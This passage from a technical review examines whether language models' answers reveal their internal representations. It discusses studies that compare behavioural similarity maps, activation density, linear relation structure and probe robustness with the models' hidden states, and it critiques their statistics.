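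The measured similarity of trained networks also depends on the test. In model stitching, a standard test, researchers connect the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer and check whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) discusses image classifiers that pass this test even though they rely on different visual cues.

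Even if training always led to the same representation, the inference about Morocco would also require that, within trained models, concepts with more consistent answers have denser representations, in a stated sense of "dense". If all concepts had equally dense representations, or if density varied for reasons unrelated to consistency, we could not infer density from the answers. No theorem about outputs implies or rules out the required relationship between consistency and density, so researchers have to look for it in the hidden states of trained models.

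## How much internal geometry has been recovered from behaviour?

Schiekiera and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between a language model's answers and its hidden states. For each of eight open-weight models, they built one map of word meanings from the model's answers and another from its hidden states for the same words. Few studies of behavioural probing pair the two measurements in this way.

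The models are all instruction-tuned and have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They answered more than 17.5 million prompts about a vocabulary of 5,000 common English nouns.

### From answers to a map of meanings

Schiekiera and colleagues used two of the psychologists' tasks described earlier. In their version of forced choice, the model picked two of 16 candidate words for a cue such as "dog". For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 words and divided them into 313 lists, so every word appeared with the cue exactly once, giving up to 626 choices. In free association, the model wrote five words of its own for each cue. The researchers repeated this 126 times with some randomness, for up to 630 words per cue.

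The answers from each task go into a table with a row for every cue and a column for every response word. Each cell counts how often the model gave that response to that cue. Some responses, such as "thing", might go with almost any cue, so the researchers reweighted the counts with a measure called positive pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PPMI}(i,j) = \max\left(0,\ \ln\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}\right)$$

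*P(i,j)* is the share of all answers that pair cue *i* with response *j*, *P(i)* is the share given to cue *i*, and *P(j)* is the share that are response *j*. If every forced-choice answer is valid, the weight of a chosen word is ln(5,000/*c*), where *c* is the number of cues for which the model chose it. A word chosen for 3,000 cues has a weight of 0.5, and a word chosen for 50 has a weight of 4.6.

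Each cue's row is now a vector, and the researchers compared every pair of rows by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The similarity between two rows is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have no responses in common. The table of similarities between all pairs of cues serves as the behavioural map.

### From hidden states to a second map

Because a word's hidden states depend on context, the researchers extracted them in four ways. The first averaged them over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word. The other three each used a single prompt, which was either the question "What is the meaning of the word dog?", the forced-choice instructions without the candidates, or the free-association instructions. Each method gives one vector per word at each layer.

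A transformer's hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction, which makes even unrelated words look similar. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average vector of the vocabulary from each word's vector. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of words, as they had for the behavioural rows.

Both maps are lists of similarities between pairs of words, although the vectors behind them have different lengths and different kinds of coordinates. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, correlates such lists. For example, if the hidden-state similarities for dog–cat, dog–truck and cat–truck are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the behavioural ones are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is 0.93, even though the dog is closer to the truck in the first map and the cat is closer in the second. With 5,000 words there are about 12.5 million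 pairs, of which the researchers sampled 500,000.

### How closely the maps agree

Schiekiera and colleagues also correlated each model's hidden-state map with three maps that use none of its answers. FastText is an older system that gives every word one fixed vector, and BERT is the fill-in-the-blank model from the consistency studies. The third map, the cross-model consensus, averages the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models. The table shows the mean correlations across all models, layers and extraction methods:

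| Map compared with a model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice therefore recovers part of the internal geometry from text alone. But its correlation of 0.43 corresponds to only about 18% of the variation in hidden-state similarities, compared with about 3% for free association (a correlation of 0.18) and about 55% for the consensus. Averaging the hidden states of several open-weight models might be a better way to map a closed model's word meanings than asking the closed model 1.5 million forced-choice questions.

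Behaviour does less well on individual words. For each word, the researchers found its *k* nearest neighbours in both maps and counted how many were the same. Forced choice and the hidden states shared 20% of neighbours with *k* = 5 and 29% with *k* = 200, where chance would give 4%. The consensus shared 51% with *k* = 5 and 56% with *k* = 200.

### What answers add to other models' hidden states

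Forced choice might do well only because it detects similarities that all language models share. To test this, Schiekiera and colleagues tried to predict a model's hidden-state similarities for words they had set aside. They fitted a regression to pairs drawn from 4,000 words and tested it on all 499,500 pairs of the remaining 1,000. The baseline used only FastText, BERT and the consensus. They then added the model's own behaviour and measured the increase in *R*², the share of variation in the unseen similarities explained by the prediction.

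Adding forced choice raised *R*² by an average of 0.022, and adding free association raised it by 0.002. The paper's overall averages imply a smaller combined gain of 0.018, from 0.569 for the baseline to 0.587 with both tasks. The appendix repeats these figures without explaining the mismatch. It also reports that without subtracting the average vector, the gain from forced choice falls to 0.004 but remains positive for every model.

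On average, a model's answers add at most about two percentage points to what other models' hidden states already explain. Some gains are larger, such as 0.159 for Google's Gemma 2 9B with hidden states averaged over ordinary sentences.

Another test shows that forced choices differ systematically between models. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a cue's similarities to 1,000 other cues. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% with free association, compared with 12.5% by chance. However, a classifier can use any stable difference between models, including habits in choosing from a list that have little to do with word meanings, so its accuracy does not show that the answers reveal a model's hidden states.

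### Why forced choice works better

Both tasks produced about the same number of answers per cue, so the difference comes from how the answers are distributed. Forced choice fills about 12% of the cells in its table. Free association fills roughly 0.1%, because each model used about 18,600 different words on average, but only about 22 for any one cue.

Two forced-choice rows would share about 78 words even if the model chose at random, so the researchers can measure whether they share more or fewer than that. Two free-association rows usually share no words, which makes their similarity exactly zero, and "dog" comes out as equally unlike "truck" and "justice". Forced choice avoids this by making the model compare weakly related words, since it must pick two of the 16 candidates even if none has much to do with dogs.

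The neighbour counts support this explanation. Free association shared 18% of each word's five nearest neighbours with the hidden states, almost as many as forced choice, which shared 20%. The gap widened only when the researchers included more distant words. Free association also improved when they compressed its table into fewer columns, which merges responses that occur with similar cues.

Consistency is a disadvantage when the same free-association prompt is repeated. If a model gave the same five associations to "dog" all 126 times, its 630 answers would contain no more information than the first five. Most of the information from forced choice comes from asking 313 different questions about each word. Asking for Morocco's capital in ten different wordings is closer to repeating the free-association prompt, because it requests the same fact each time.

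### Which words and which layers

Forced choice matched the hidden states better for frequent words, with a correlation of 0.37 for the least frequent third of the vocabulary, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most frequent third. Schiekiera and colleagues take this as a sign that behaviour gives more reliable estimates for frequent words. Less noise in the hidden states for frequent words would also raise the correlation. All 5,000 nouns are fairly common, so the results don't show what happens with rare ones.

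The advantage of forced choice over free association was largest for abstract nouns. The difference in correlation was 0.32 for words about thinking and 0.29 for words about feelings, but only 0.15 for animals and 0.10 for food. Perhaps a model's first associations with "dog" place the word fairly well among the animals, while its first associations with "belief" are less informative.

The correlation also depends on which hidden states are used. Forced choice had an average correlation of 0.46 with hidden states taken from either set of task instructions, but 0.35 with those averaged over ordinary sentences. The match was best about 30% of the way through the network for single prompts and about 72% for averaged sentences. Across combinations of model and extraction method, the correlation ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B. Someone with only the answers cannot tell which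 set of hidden states they match best.

The study is also limited to English and to open models that are not especially large. Its results are correlations, so they don't show whether the measured hidden states produce the answers. The researchers call for experiments that change activations directly. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* did something similar in 2025 by altering words' input vectors and measuring how the model's associations changed.

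### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Other researchers have tried to recover the properties that make items similar, as well as the similarities themselves. They show a participant three objects and ask which is the odd one out. The remaining two are the pair the participant considers most alike. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced a large set of such judgements by people, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They might go together when the third object is a table, since both are food, but not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

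Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from each of two closed models. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision saw pictures. The researchers then looked for a list of non-negative numbers for each object that would predict the choices. If the three objects have vectors *x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>* and *x<sub>k</sub>*, the predicted probability that *i* and *j* go together is

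$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, with a tomato at (1, 0), milk at (1, 1), wine at (0.5, 1.5) and a table at (0, 0). The tomato and the milk are paired with 58% probability when the third object is the table, but 23% when it is the wine.

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model and labelled most of them with simple terms such as "animal-related" or "food-related". The dimensions predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices on new triplets, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because GPT-3.5 sometimes changed its answer when asked again, the highest achievable score was about 65%. Dimensions recovered from the odd-one-out task can therefore summarise a closed model's choices well, but this alone does not show that the model uses the same dimensions internally.

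In a smaller part of the study, Du and colleagues took 48 objects and compared the similarities implied by two open-weight models' choices with the similarities between the models' internal vectors. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL 7B, which accepts images. These are in the same range as the forced-choice results, although the vectors came only from Llama's last layer and the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images. The correlation for Qwen2-VL may be low because the rest of the network also affects its choices.

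Qwen2-VL's choices also matched human choices (0.70) much better than they matched its own image vectors (0.38). A behavioural map can therefore look sensible and human without accurately reflecting the particular internal vectors a researcher measures. This limits what one can infer about those vectors from later work that uses people as the standard. For example, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) builds similarity maps from about 91,560 triplets of 48 objects and correlates the models' maps with a human one. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) simplifies the analysis by recovering comparable dimensions from a table of pairwise similarities, but it tests this on human judgements.

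### When the map changes with the task

Mapping a model's concepts from its behaviour is harder if different tasks produce different maps. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether they do, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They mapped these 30 concepts from three tasks: listing each concept's features, choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. They compared maps by measuring how much of the variation in one map's distances the other accounted for.

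The human maps agreed well, at 96%, 84% and 72% for the three pairs of tasks, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States. GPT-3's maps from features and word choices agreed at 72%, about as well as the worst-matching human pair, but its map from ratings accounted for less than half the variation in either of the others. GPT-3's feature map accounted for 66% of the variation in a map from its internal vectors, so how well behaviour matched internals again depended on the task.

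Suresh and colleagues suggest that a language model may lack the stable conceptual "core" that many theories attribute to people, because its vector for a word always depends on the surrounding text. But a map can also be poor because the model performs the task badly. FLAN-T5 XXL's similarity ratings did not separate tools from reptiles, though most of the other maps in the study clearly did. It seems more likely that the rating task did not reveal this distinction than that the model lacked it.

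These models are also old, and later results are more mixed. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared two ways of asking what distinguishes one emotion from another and found that language models answered more consistently across the two methods than people did. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used internal representations from Llama 3 70B to predict how people judge similarity, sort things into categories and rate them on scales. The same representations were useful for all three tasks, which is evidence against the model having only a separate structure for each task. However, they were used to predict people's behaviour rather than the model's.

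### Similarity and density

All these studies recover which items are similar, whereas the inference about Morocco concerns how densely a model represents one item. Rotating a model's hidden states can change activation density but leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so representational similarity analysis gives the same result at the lowest density as at the highest. The number of active features can't be inferred from similarity either, since two words can have a cosine of 0.8 whether each activates five features or five hundred. The similarity between two words also doesn't show how many internal routes lead to an answer about either of them.

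Neighbourhood density is the closest of the five senses to what these studies measure, but their methods miss much of it. In the example with the dog, the cat and the truck, adding the same vector to all three hidden states could raise their similarities from 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55. This would make the neighbourhood denser but leave the correlation with behaviour at 0.93. Counting shared neighbours also misses density, because every word has five nearest neighbours, however far away they are. So does forced choice, because the model must pick two words from every list, however many close relatives the cue has in the vocabulary.

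In this research, the words "dense" and "sparse" describe the data and the analysis, not the model's internal representations. Schiekiera and colleagues call the forced-choice table dense because many of its cells are filled. Du and colleagues report that three to eight dimensions per object are enough to explain nearly all of the predictable part of GPT-3.5's choices, but their fitting method penalises large numbers of active dimensions, so it would favour a sparse description of any model.

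Suresh and colleagues' feature lists show that the density of such a table depends on how the model is questioned. When GPT-3 listed features freely, its answers filled 786 of the 17,400 cells in a table of concepts and features, or 4.5%. The researchers then asked the same model a yes-or-no question about every cell, such as whether alligators are ectothermic, and the filled share rose to 45%.

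## Are easy and familiar inputs represented more densely?

If models represented familiar subjects more densely and answered questions about them more consistently, consistent answers would be indirect evidence of density. Jin and colleagues provide the closest evidence for the claim about density. They measured activation density directly and found that it fell as tasks became harder.

For each prompt, the researchers took one vector, the last token's hidden state in the final layer, which they call the last hidden state. They used open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, because the pattern was less stable when they wrote it out.

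### Four kinds of difficulty

| Kind of difficulty | What varied | Effect on the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics | 500 problems at five levels (MATH-500), and 10,000 problems with difficulty scores from about 1 to 10 (from DeepMATH-103K) | Sparser for harder problems |
| More answer options | The same multiple-choice questions with 10, 15 or 20 options | Sparser with more options in nearly all of 14 subjects |
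| Contradictory context | Questions that followed a true or a false statement | Sparser after false statements |
| Longer context | The same questions after background text of about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Sparser after longer texts |

To add answer options, Jin and colleagues altered existing wrong ones, for example by flipping a sign or changing a unit. The false statements contradicted things the model had presumably learned in training. One was that an equation shows that nine expressions are equal, when it shows that two are. In Qwen2.5 3B, false statements raised Top-5% Energy by about 0.06 and lowered effective rank by about 0.03. Larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same pattern.

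### From averages to single questions

On MATH-500, the correlation between difficulty and each measure of density was above 0.89 in absolute value for Qwen2.5 7B. Jin and colleagues do not state in their text whether they correlated 500 individual problems or the averages for five difficulty levels. Averages are much more likely, because they also report a correlation of −0.915 between Top-10% Energy and accuracy. The model's answer to a single problem is either right or wrong, and a two-valued score can't correlate more strongly than 0.80 with a measure that follows a bell curve. If the 0.89 correlation comes from five averages, its p-value is about 0.04, which is modest evidence.

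Correlations were much weaker on DeepMATH-103K. The correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. If both variables follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.13 means that the harder of two randomly chosen problems has the sparser hidden state 54% of the time. At 0.27, this rises to 59%. Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10<sup>−119</sup> for Qwen2.5 7B, but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce a p-value that small.

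Averaging can turn a weak trend into an almost straight line. MATH-500 has about a hundred problems per level, so most of the differences between problems of the same level cancel out in the average. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy for individual inputs. That noise is a serious problem for the inference about Morocco, which concerns a single concept.

The trend can still be useful. Jin and colleagues used density to choose worked examples about as difficult as each MATH-500 problem, and Qwen2.5 7B then solved 76.6% of the problems. With examples chosen by Auto-CoT, an existing method, it solved 75.2%, or seven fewer of the 500 problems.

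The result also depends on the layer. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was −0.09, so harder problems had slightly *denser* hidden states there. Activation density depends on the coordinate system, so even the last-layer result describes the coordinates that training happened to produce.

### What changes along with difficulty

Some of these manipulations change more than difficulty. Extra options make the prompt longer and give the model more letters to choose from, and background text can add tens of thousands of tokens. Harder mathematics problems may also be longer or contain rarer symbols. Any of these differences might affect density even if difficulty stayed the same.

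Jin and colleagues' own data show how much a small change to the prompt can matter. They put different texts in front of questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" and averaged the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Text before the question | Example | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related and true | On the inside, bananas are white. | 0.57 |
| Irrelevant and true | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.58 |
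| Related and false | On the inside, bananas are green. | 0.60 |
| Random word | Promotion | 0.76 |

Top-5% Energy rose by about 0.03 when a false statement about bananas replaced a true one, and by 0.19 when a stray word replaced the true statement. The question about mangoes and the model's knowledge of them were the same each time. Length alone can't explain these differences, since the prompt with the stray word is the shortest.

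Jin and colleagues argue that the stray word makes the prompt unlike the model's training text. If so, density reflects how familiar the whole prompt is, not just its subject. Wording 5 of the Morocco question begins "I keep forgetting which city is the capital of Morocco". Its last hidden state could be denser or sparser than wording 1's, even if the model answers "Rabat" to both and uses the same stored information. A researcher who measured density from a single wording might mistake an effect of phrasing for a property of the concept.

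The effective ranks that Jin and colleagues report for these prompts also conflict with their own definition. The average for related and true statements is 0.67, but under that definition it can't exceed 0.5 if the top 5% of coordinates hold 57% of the energy on average. Jin and colleagues may have used a different formula for this comparison, so the energy figures are safer to rely on.

### Training a transformer from scratch

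Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. They could not count how often similar problems appeared in Qwen2.5's training data, so they trained their own transformers on artificial facts. Each fact links two numbered entities by a numbered relation, as in "Q12 P5 Q40", and the transformers learn to predict the last entity. Rules connect the relations. For family relations, one such rule would be that if Y is X's mother and Z is Y's sister, then Z is X's aunt.

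They then tested the networks on three sets of facts. The easy facts came from the training data. The medium and hard facts were new to the networks but followed from the rules. Medium facts took at least three steps to derive, and hard facts took one or two. Facts that needed fewer steps were harder because short rules often allow several correct endings. The hard set therefore differs from the others in ambiguity as well as familiarity.

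Harder facts had consistently sparser hidden states only in the largest network, which had 1.34 billion parameters. Its Top-5% Energy, in per cent, was:

| Training steps | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 30.28 | 30.54 | 30.84 |
| 2,000 | 30.00 | 30.23 | 30.55 |
| 2,500 | 29.60 | 29.75 | 30.11 |

The difference between easy and hard facts is only about half a percentage point, even though at 2,500 steps the network's accuracy was 81% on the easy facts and 38% on the hard ones.

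Jin and colleagues also followed this network for 5,000 steps, measuring density on a fixed set of training facts. At first its activations became more concentrated. Top-5% Energy rose from 27.5% to a peak of nearly 32% after about 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from around 10% to above 60%. By the end, Energy had fallen back to 27.8% and accuracy was about 75%. A network about an eighth of the size followed a similar path.

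In their interpretation, the network first selects a few useful features and later spreads the information over many. Only familiar inputs complete this second phase, so their representations become dense while those of unfamiliar inputs stay sparse.

Two details of the data don't fit this explanation well. Between 1,500 and 2,500 steps, Top-5% Energy fell by 0.68 points for easy facts and 0.73 for hard ones, so the hard facts became denser just as fast, although accuracy on them barely changed (37% to 38%). The network also ended training with almost the same density it started with. Its Top-5% Energy at both points was close to the 27.9% expected of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, so we can't tell from high density alone whether a network has mastered a pattern or is untrained.

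### A theory of the two phases

Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical account of the two phases. It describes how training moves the hidden state *h<sub>i</sub>* of example *i*:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} K_{ik}\,g_k \;-\; \lambda h_i \;+\; r_i$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is the gradient for example *k*, or how its error changes with its hidden state. *K<sub>ik</sub>* measures how strongly learning from example *k* moves the hidden state of example *i*, and *r<sub>i</sub>* stands for the remaining influences. The term −λ*h<sub>i</sub>* comes from weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking the weights.

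Jin and colleagues use this equation to track the average absolute value of the coordinates. Early in training, weight decay dominates and the average falls. Later, if enough examples are still hard and several other conditions hold, the gradients from those examples push the active coordinates away from zero and the average rises. They prove the fall and the rise each under its own assumptions, and note that the theorem does not show that a single training run must go through both.

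The theory also falls short of explaining the experiment:

- The average absolute value depends on the size of a vector as well as its density. Shrinking (5,5,5,5) to (1,1,1,1) lowers the average from 5 to 1, but Top-25% Energy stays at 25%.
- Weight decay drives the early fall, but Jin and colleagues trained their networks without it.
- The later rise comes from examples the network still gets wrong. The explanation based on familiarity needs the mastered examples to become denser.

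The two-phase pattern is therefore an observation about small trained networks that still lacks a good explanation. It also concerns activation density alone.

### Frequency and linear structure

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured familiarity directly by counting how often pairs such as a country and its largest city appeared in the same stretch of training text. It used OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J, whose training text is public. For the OLMo models, this meant searching about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names.

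They then tested whether a model handles a relation in a simple way. For "capital of", a single linear map would take the hidden state for any country, *s*, to the hidden state from which the model produces its capital, *o*:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples of each relation. They tested these estimates by using them to edit a subject's hidden state and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. For example, editing the hidden state for "Miles Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the" might change the model's continuation from "trumpet" to "guitar". They call the success rate of these edits causality.

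Across 24 relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the two names occurred together. Causality usually exceeded 0.9 once this number passed about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B, whether the model reached that threshold early or late in training.

This is good evidence that data coverage affects how a model encodes facts, but linear structure is not one of the five senses of "dense". Rotating all the hidden states would change *W*, but the map would work just as well, regardless of how the rotation affected activation density. The counts also cover only half of data coverage, since they measure how often a pair occurs but not how many wordings it appears in.

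A model can also answer well without this structure. After five worked examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for this relation was 44%. The stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also used a model to estimate how often the object of a fact, such as "Rabat", had occurred in its training text. With measures of linear structure inside the model, about 70% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. With only behavioural measures, the model's accuracy and the probability of the correct answer, the estimates were barely better than guessing the average count. Even the internal measures hardly helped to estimate how often the subject and object occurred together, which is closer to the coverage of a fact. They did not test consistency across reformulations, which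 might do better than accuracy and probability.

### Frequency and the amount of computation

Producing familiar outputs seems to require less of the network. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a model's computation is necessary to reproduce its output distribution. This computation density differs from the five kinds of density discussed so far.

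They treat each operation as a connection in a graph, such as one attention head carrying information from one token to another. For a 100-token text, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million connections. Their method starts from the last token in the final layer and works backwards, building a smaller graph by adding the connections that contribute the largest vectors. At 26 sizes of this smaller graph, they set all connections outside it to zero and compare the resulting output distribution with the original. An input has high computation density if the difference between the two distributions stays large until the smaller graph includes many connections.

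They tested ten models on several thousand passages from Wikipedia. About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most probable next token. Computation density was lower when that token was common, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45 across models. It was higher when the model was less certain, with an average correlation of 0.22.

Jin and colleagues associate easy inputs with dense activations, while Kervadec and colleagues associate predictable outputs with sparse computation. These results are compatible, because a few operations can write a vector that is spread over every coordinate. But if a model answers questions about Morocco easily, inferring that it represents Morocco densely would be right by the first measure and wrong by the second.

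How much computation researchers find also depends heavily on their method. In an earlier paper, *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), the same team concluded that language models generally use dense computation. One model, OLMo 2 7B, needed about 30% of its connections to recover the most probable token. The later paper ranks connections differently and describes "pervasive sparsity". But both papers associate denser computation with rarer words and less certain predictions, and find that different models tend to use denser computation on the same inputs.

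### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured consistency across reformulations and activation density on the same items. Several come close:

- *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) records answers and internal states for five wordings of a counting instruction. The correct answer was 10. For two of the wordings, the hidden state entering a late layer of Llama 3.2 3B pointed to 10, but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. The study examines which number the hidden state favours, not its density.
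- *Before the Word* (2026) compares hidden states across paraphrased descriptions, for items with and without naming failure. The results differ between models, and they concern how well the hidden states match.
- *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures whether rare autoencoder features stay active when a sentence is paraphrased. These measurements do not involve the model's answers.
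- *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) combines consistency across paraphrases with internal indicators, but its purpose is to detect reasoning that a model does not write out. Its paraphrases also illustrate a practical problem. For 69% of questions, the two generated paraphrases were identical.

Without such a study, one could try to connect density and consistency through familiarity. According to *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), models trained on more text are less sensitive to paraphrase, so familiarity may well increase both density and consistency.

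However, we can infer little about the correlation between two properties from their correlations with a third. Suppose difficulty has a correlation of −0.27 with density, as in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and −0.6 with consistency. If difficulty were the only connection between density and consistency, their correlation would be 0.16. Without that assumption, it could be anything from −0.61 to 0.93.

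## Do stable answers rest on stable internal states?

Apart from any claim about density, the inference about Morocco assumes that when a model answers "Rabat" to every wording, something inside it stays the same too. The hidden states themselves differ from one wording to the next, but researchers can look for several kinds of stability:

- Availability: for each wording, a trained probe fitted to that wording's hidden states can extract the information.
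- Shared readout: a single trained probe works for all the wordings.
- Shared components: the same attention heads and small networks produce the answer.
- Similarity: the hidden states for different wordings point in nearly the same direction.

A model's hidden states can encode truth in two languages without a shared readout. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is large for true statements in English, and the second is large for true statements in French. A probe trained on English statements would work in English and one trained on French statements would work in French, but the English probe would fail on French statements.

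### Separating true from false after a rewording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested availability in ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took true and false statements and added typos or stray punctuation, translated them into French and Spanish, and reordered the words in the style of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated the statements, which makes true ones false and false ones true.

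For each version, they took the hidden state of the last token and trained both a linear classifier and a small neural network to separate true statements from false ones. They scored both classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Earlier studies often trained a probe on ordinary statements and tested it on altered ones. If it failed, the fault might have been in the probe rather than the model. Haller and colleagues instead trained new probes on every altered version, more than 2,000 in all. When even a probe trained on the altered statements does badly, the information has become harder to extract from the model's hidden states for those statements.

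They also measured the models' behaviour on the same statements, which makes the study one of the few paired measurements of how models respond to rewording. They used a method called P(True), in which the prompt shows a statement and asks whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

To compare the changes on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text of *N* tokens:

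$$\text{PPL}(u) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is a token and *u<sub><i</sub>* is the text before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Haller and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign that a text is unlike the model's training data.

On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 by all three measures. The AUC fell as the wording became less familiar. The table shows how steeply it fell with perplexity in some of the models, with more negative slopes meaning a faster decline:

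| Model | Small neural network | Linear classifier | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

Results on harder material were mixed. With the small neural network, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −1.76 on exam questions (MMLU), −0.77 on questions that need some reasoning (OpenBookQA) and −0.46 on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

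These numbers are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but the slope for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU is −5.30. If they had standardized both variables, each slope would equal a correlation and couldn't fall below −1.

The decline is also less universal than the paper claims. On MMLU, the small neural network's slopes for the two Gemma 3 models are slightly positive, at 0.29 and 0.08, with standard errors at least as large as the slopes. A flat slope doesn't prove robustness, because accuracy can't fall much if the classifier never worked. This may explain why the linear classifier's slope for Gemma 3 4B is 0.00 on all four datasets.

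### Lost information or a badly placed test

A lower AUC may mean that the information has moved to a different layer. Haller and colleagues tested six layers in most models, picked the one that worked best on the original statements and used it for all the altered ones, but truth might be easier to read from another layer after a statement is translated. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, they tested four layers between the 16th and the 28th and two near the end, so they skipped more than half of the network.

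This could help explain why the judgements of Llama 3.1 70B, measured by P(True), declined more slowly than those of Llama 3.1 8B, even though its hidden states seem the least robust of those in the table. When a model judges a statement, it can also use attention to draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens, while the trained probes use only that of the last token. The 70B model's judgements could therefore be fairly stable even though the information became hard to read from the last token's hidden state.

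Negation had the opposite effect. When Haller and colleagues negated the simple statements, the AUC of newly fitted probes did not change, but P(True) got noticeably worse. The hidden states still separated true from false, but the models were less able to express the difference in their answers. This is compatible with Friedman and Duede's example of a trained probe that failed on negated statements, because a newly fitted probe can succeed where an existing one fails. The hidden states contain the information for both kinds of statement, but perhaps not in a form that a single probe can read for both.

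Haller and colleagues also repeated the test on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The AUC was higher for these questions, but it declined at least as fast. The small neural network's slope was −0.67 for the correctly answered questions and −0.53 for all questions, while P(True)'s slopes were −0.67 and −0.59, respectively.

A correct answer to a question's standard wording is therefore poor evidence that the information behind it will remain easy to read after a rewording. This finding doesn't cover consistent answers, because the researchers chose questions that the model got right once, in their original form, and the model's judgements of them also became less reliable with rewording. Testing the inference about Morocco would require questions that the model kept answering correctly after rewording.

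### Familiar topics were not more robust

If data coverage made representations robust, one would expect smaller declines on familiar topics. Haller and colleagues compared 57 MMLU topics in Llama 3.1 8B and found no such pattern:

| Topic | Perplexity | AUC before changes | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | 19.29 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| Sociology | 16.03 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Marketing | 15.44 | 0.91 | −0.79 |
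| High school US history | 6.34 | 0.81 | −1.80 |
| Professional medicine | 4.99 | 0.77 | −2.25 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that more training text on a topic may do little for robustness. But some topics had little room to decline. Electrical engineering started at 0.64, which is 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.31 above guessing for US history. They excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes for the same reason, as its AUC on the simple statements was 0.59.

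Another problem is that the five topics with the steepest declines (three history topics, law and medicine) also have the longest questions. The later words of a long passage are easier to predict because the model has more context, which lowers perplexity even if the subject is rare in the training text. Long questions also received more stray punctuation because the researchers inserted it at regular intervals.

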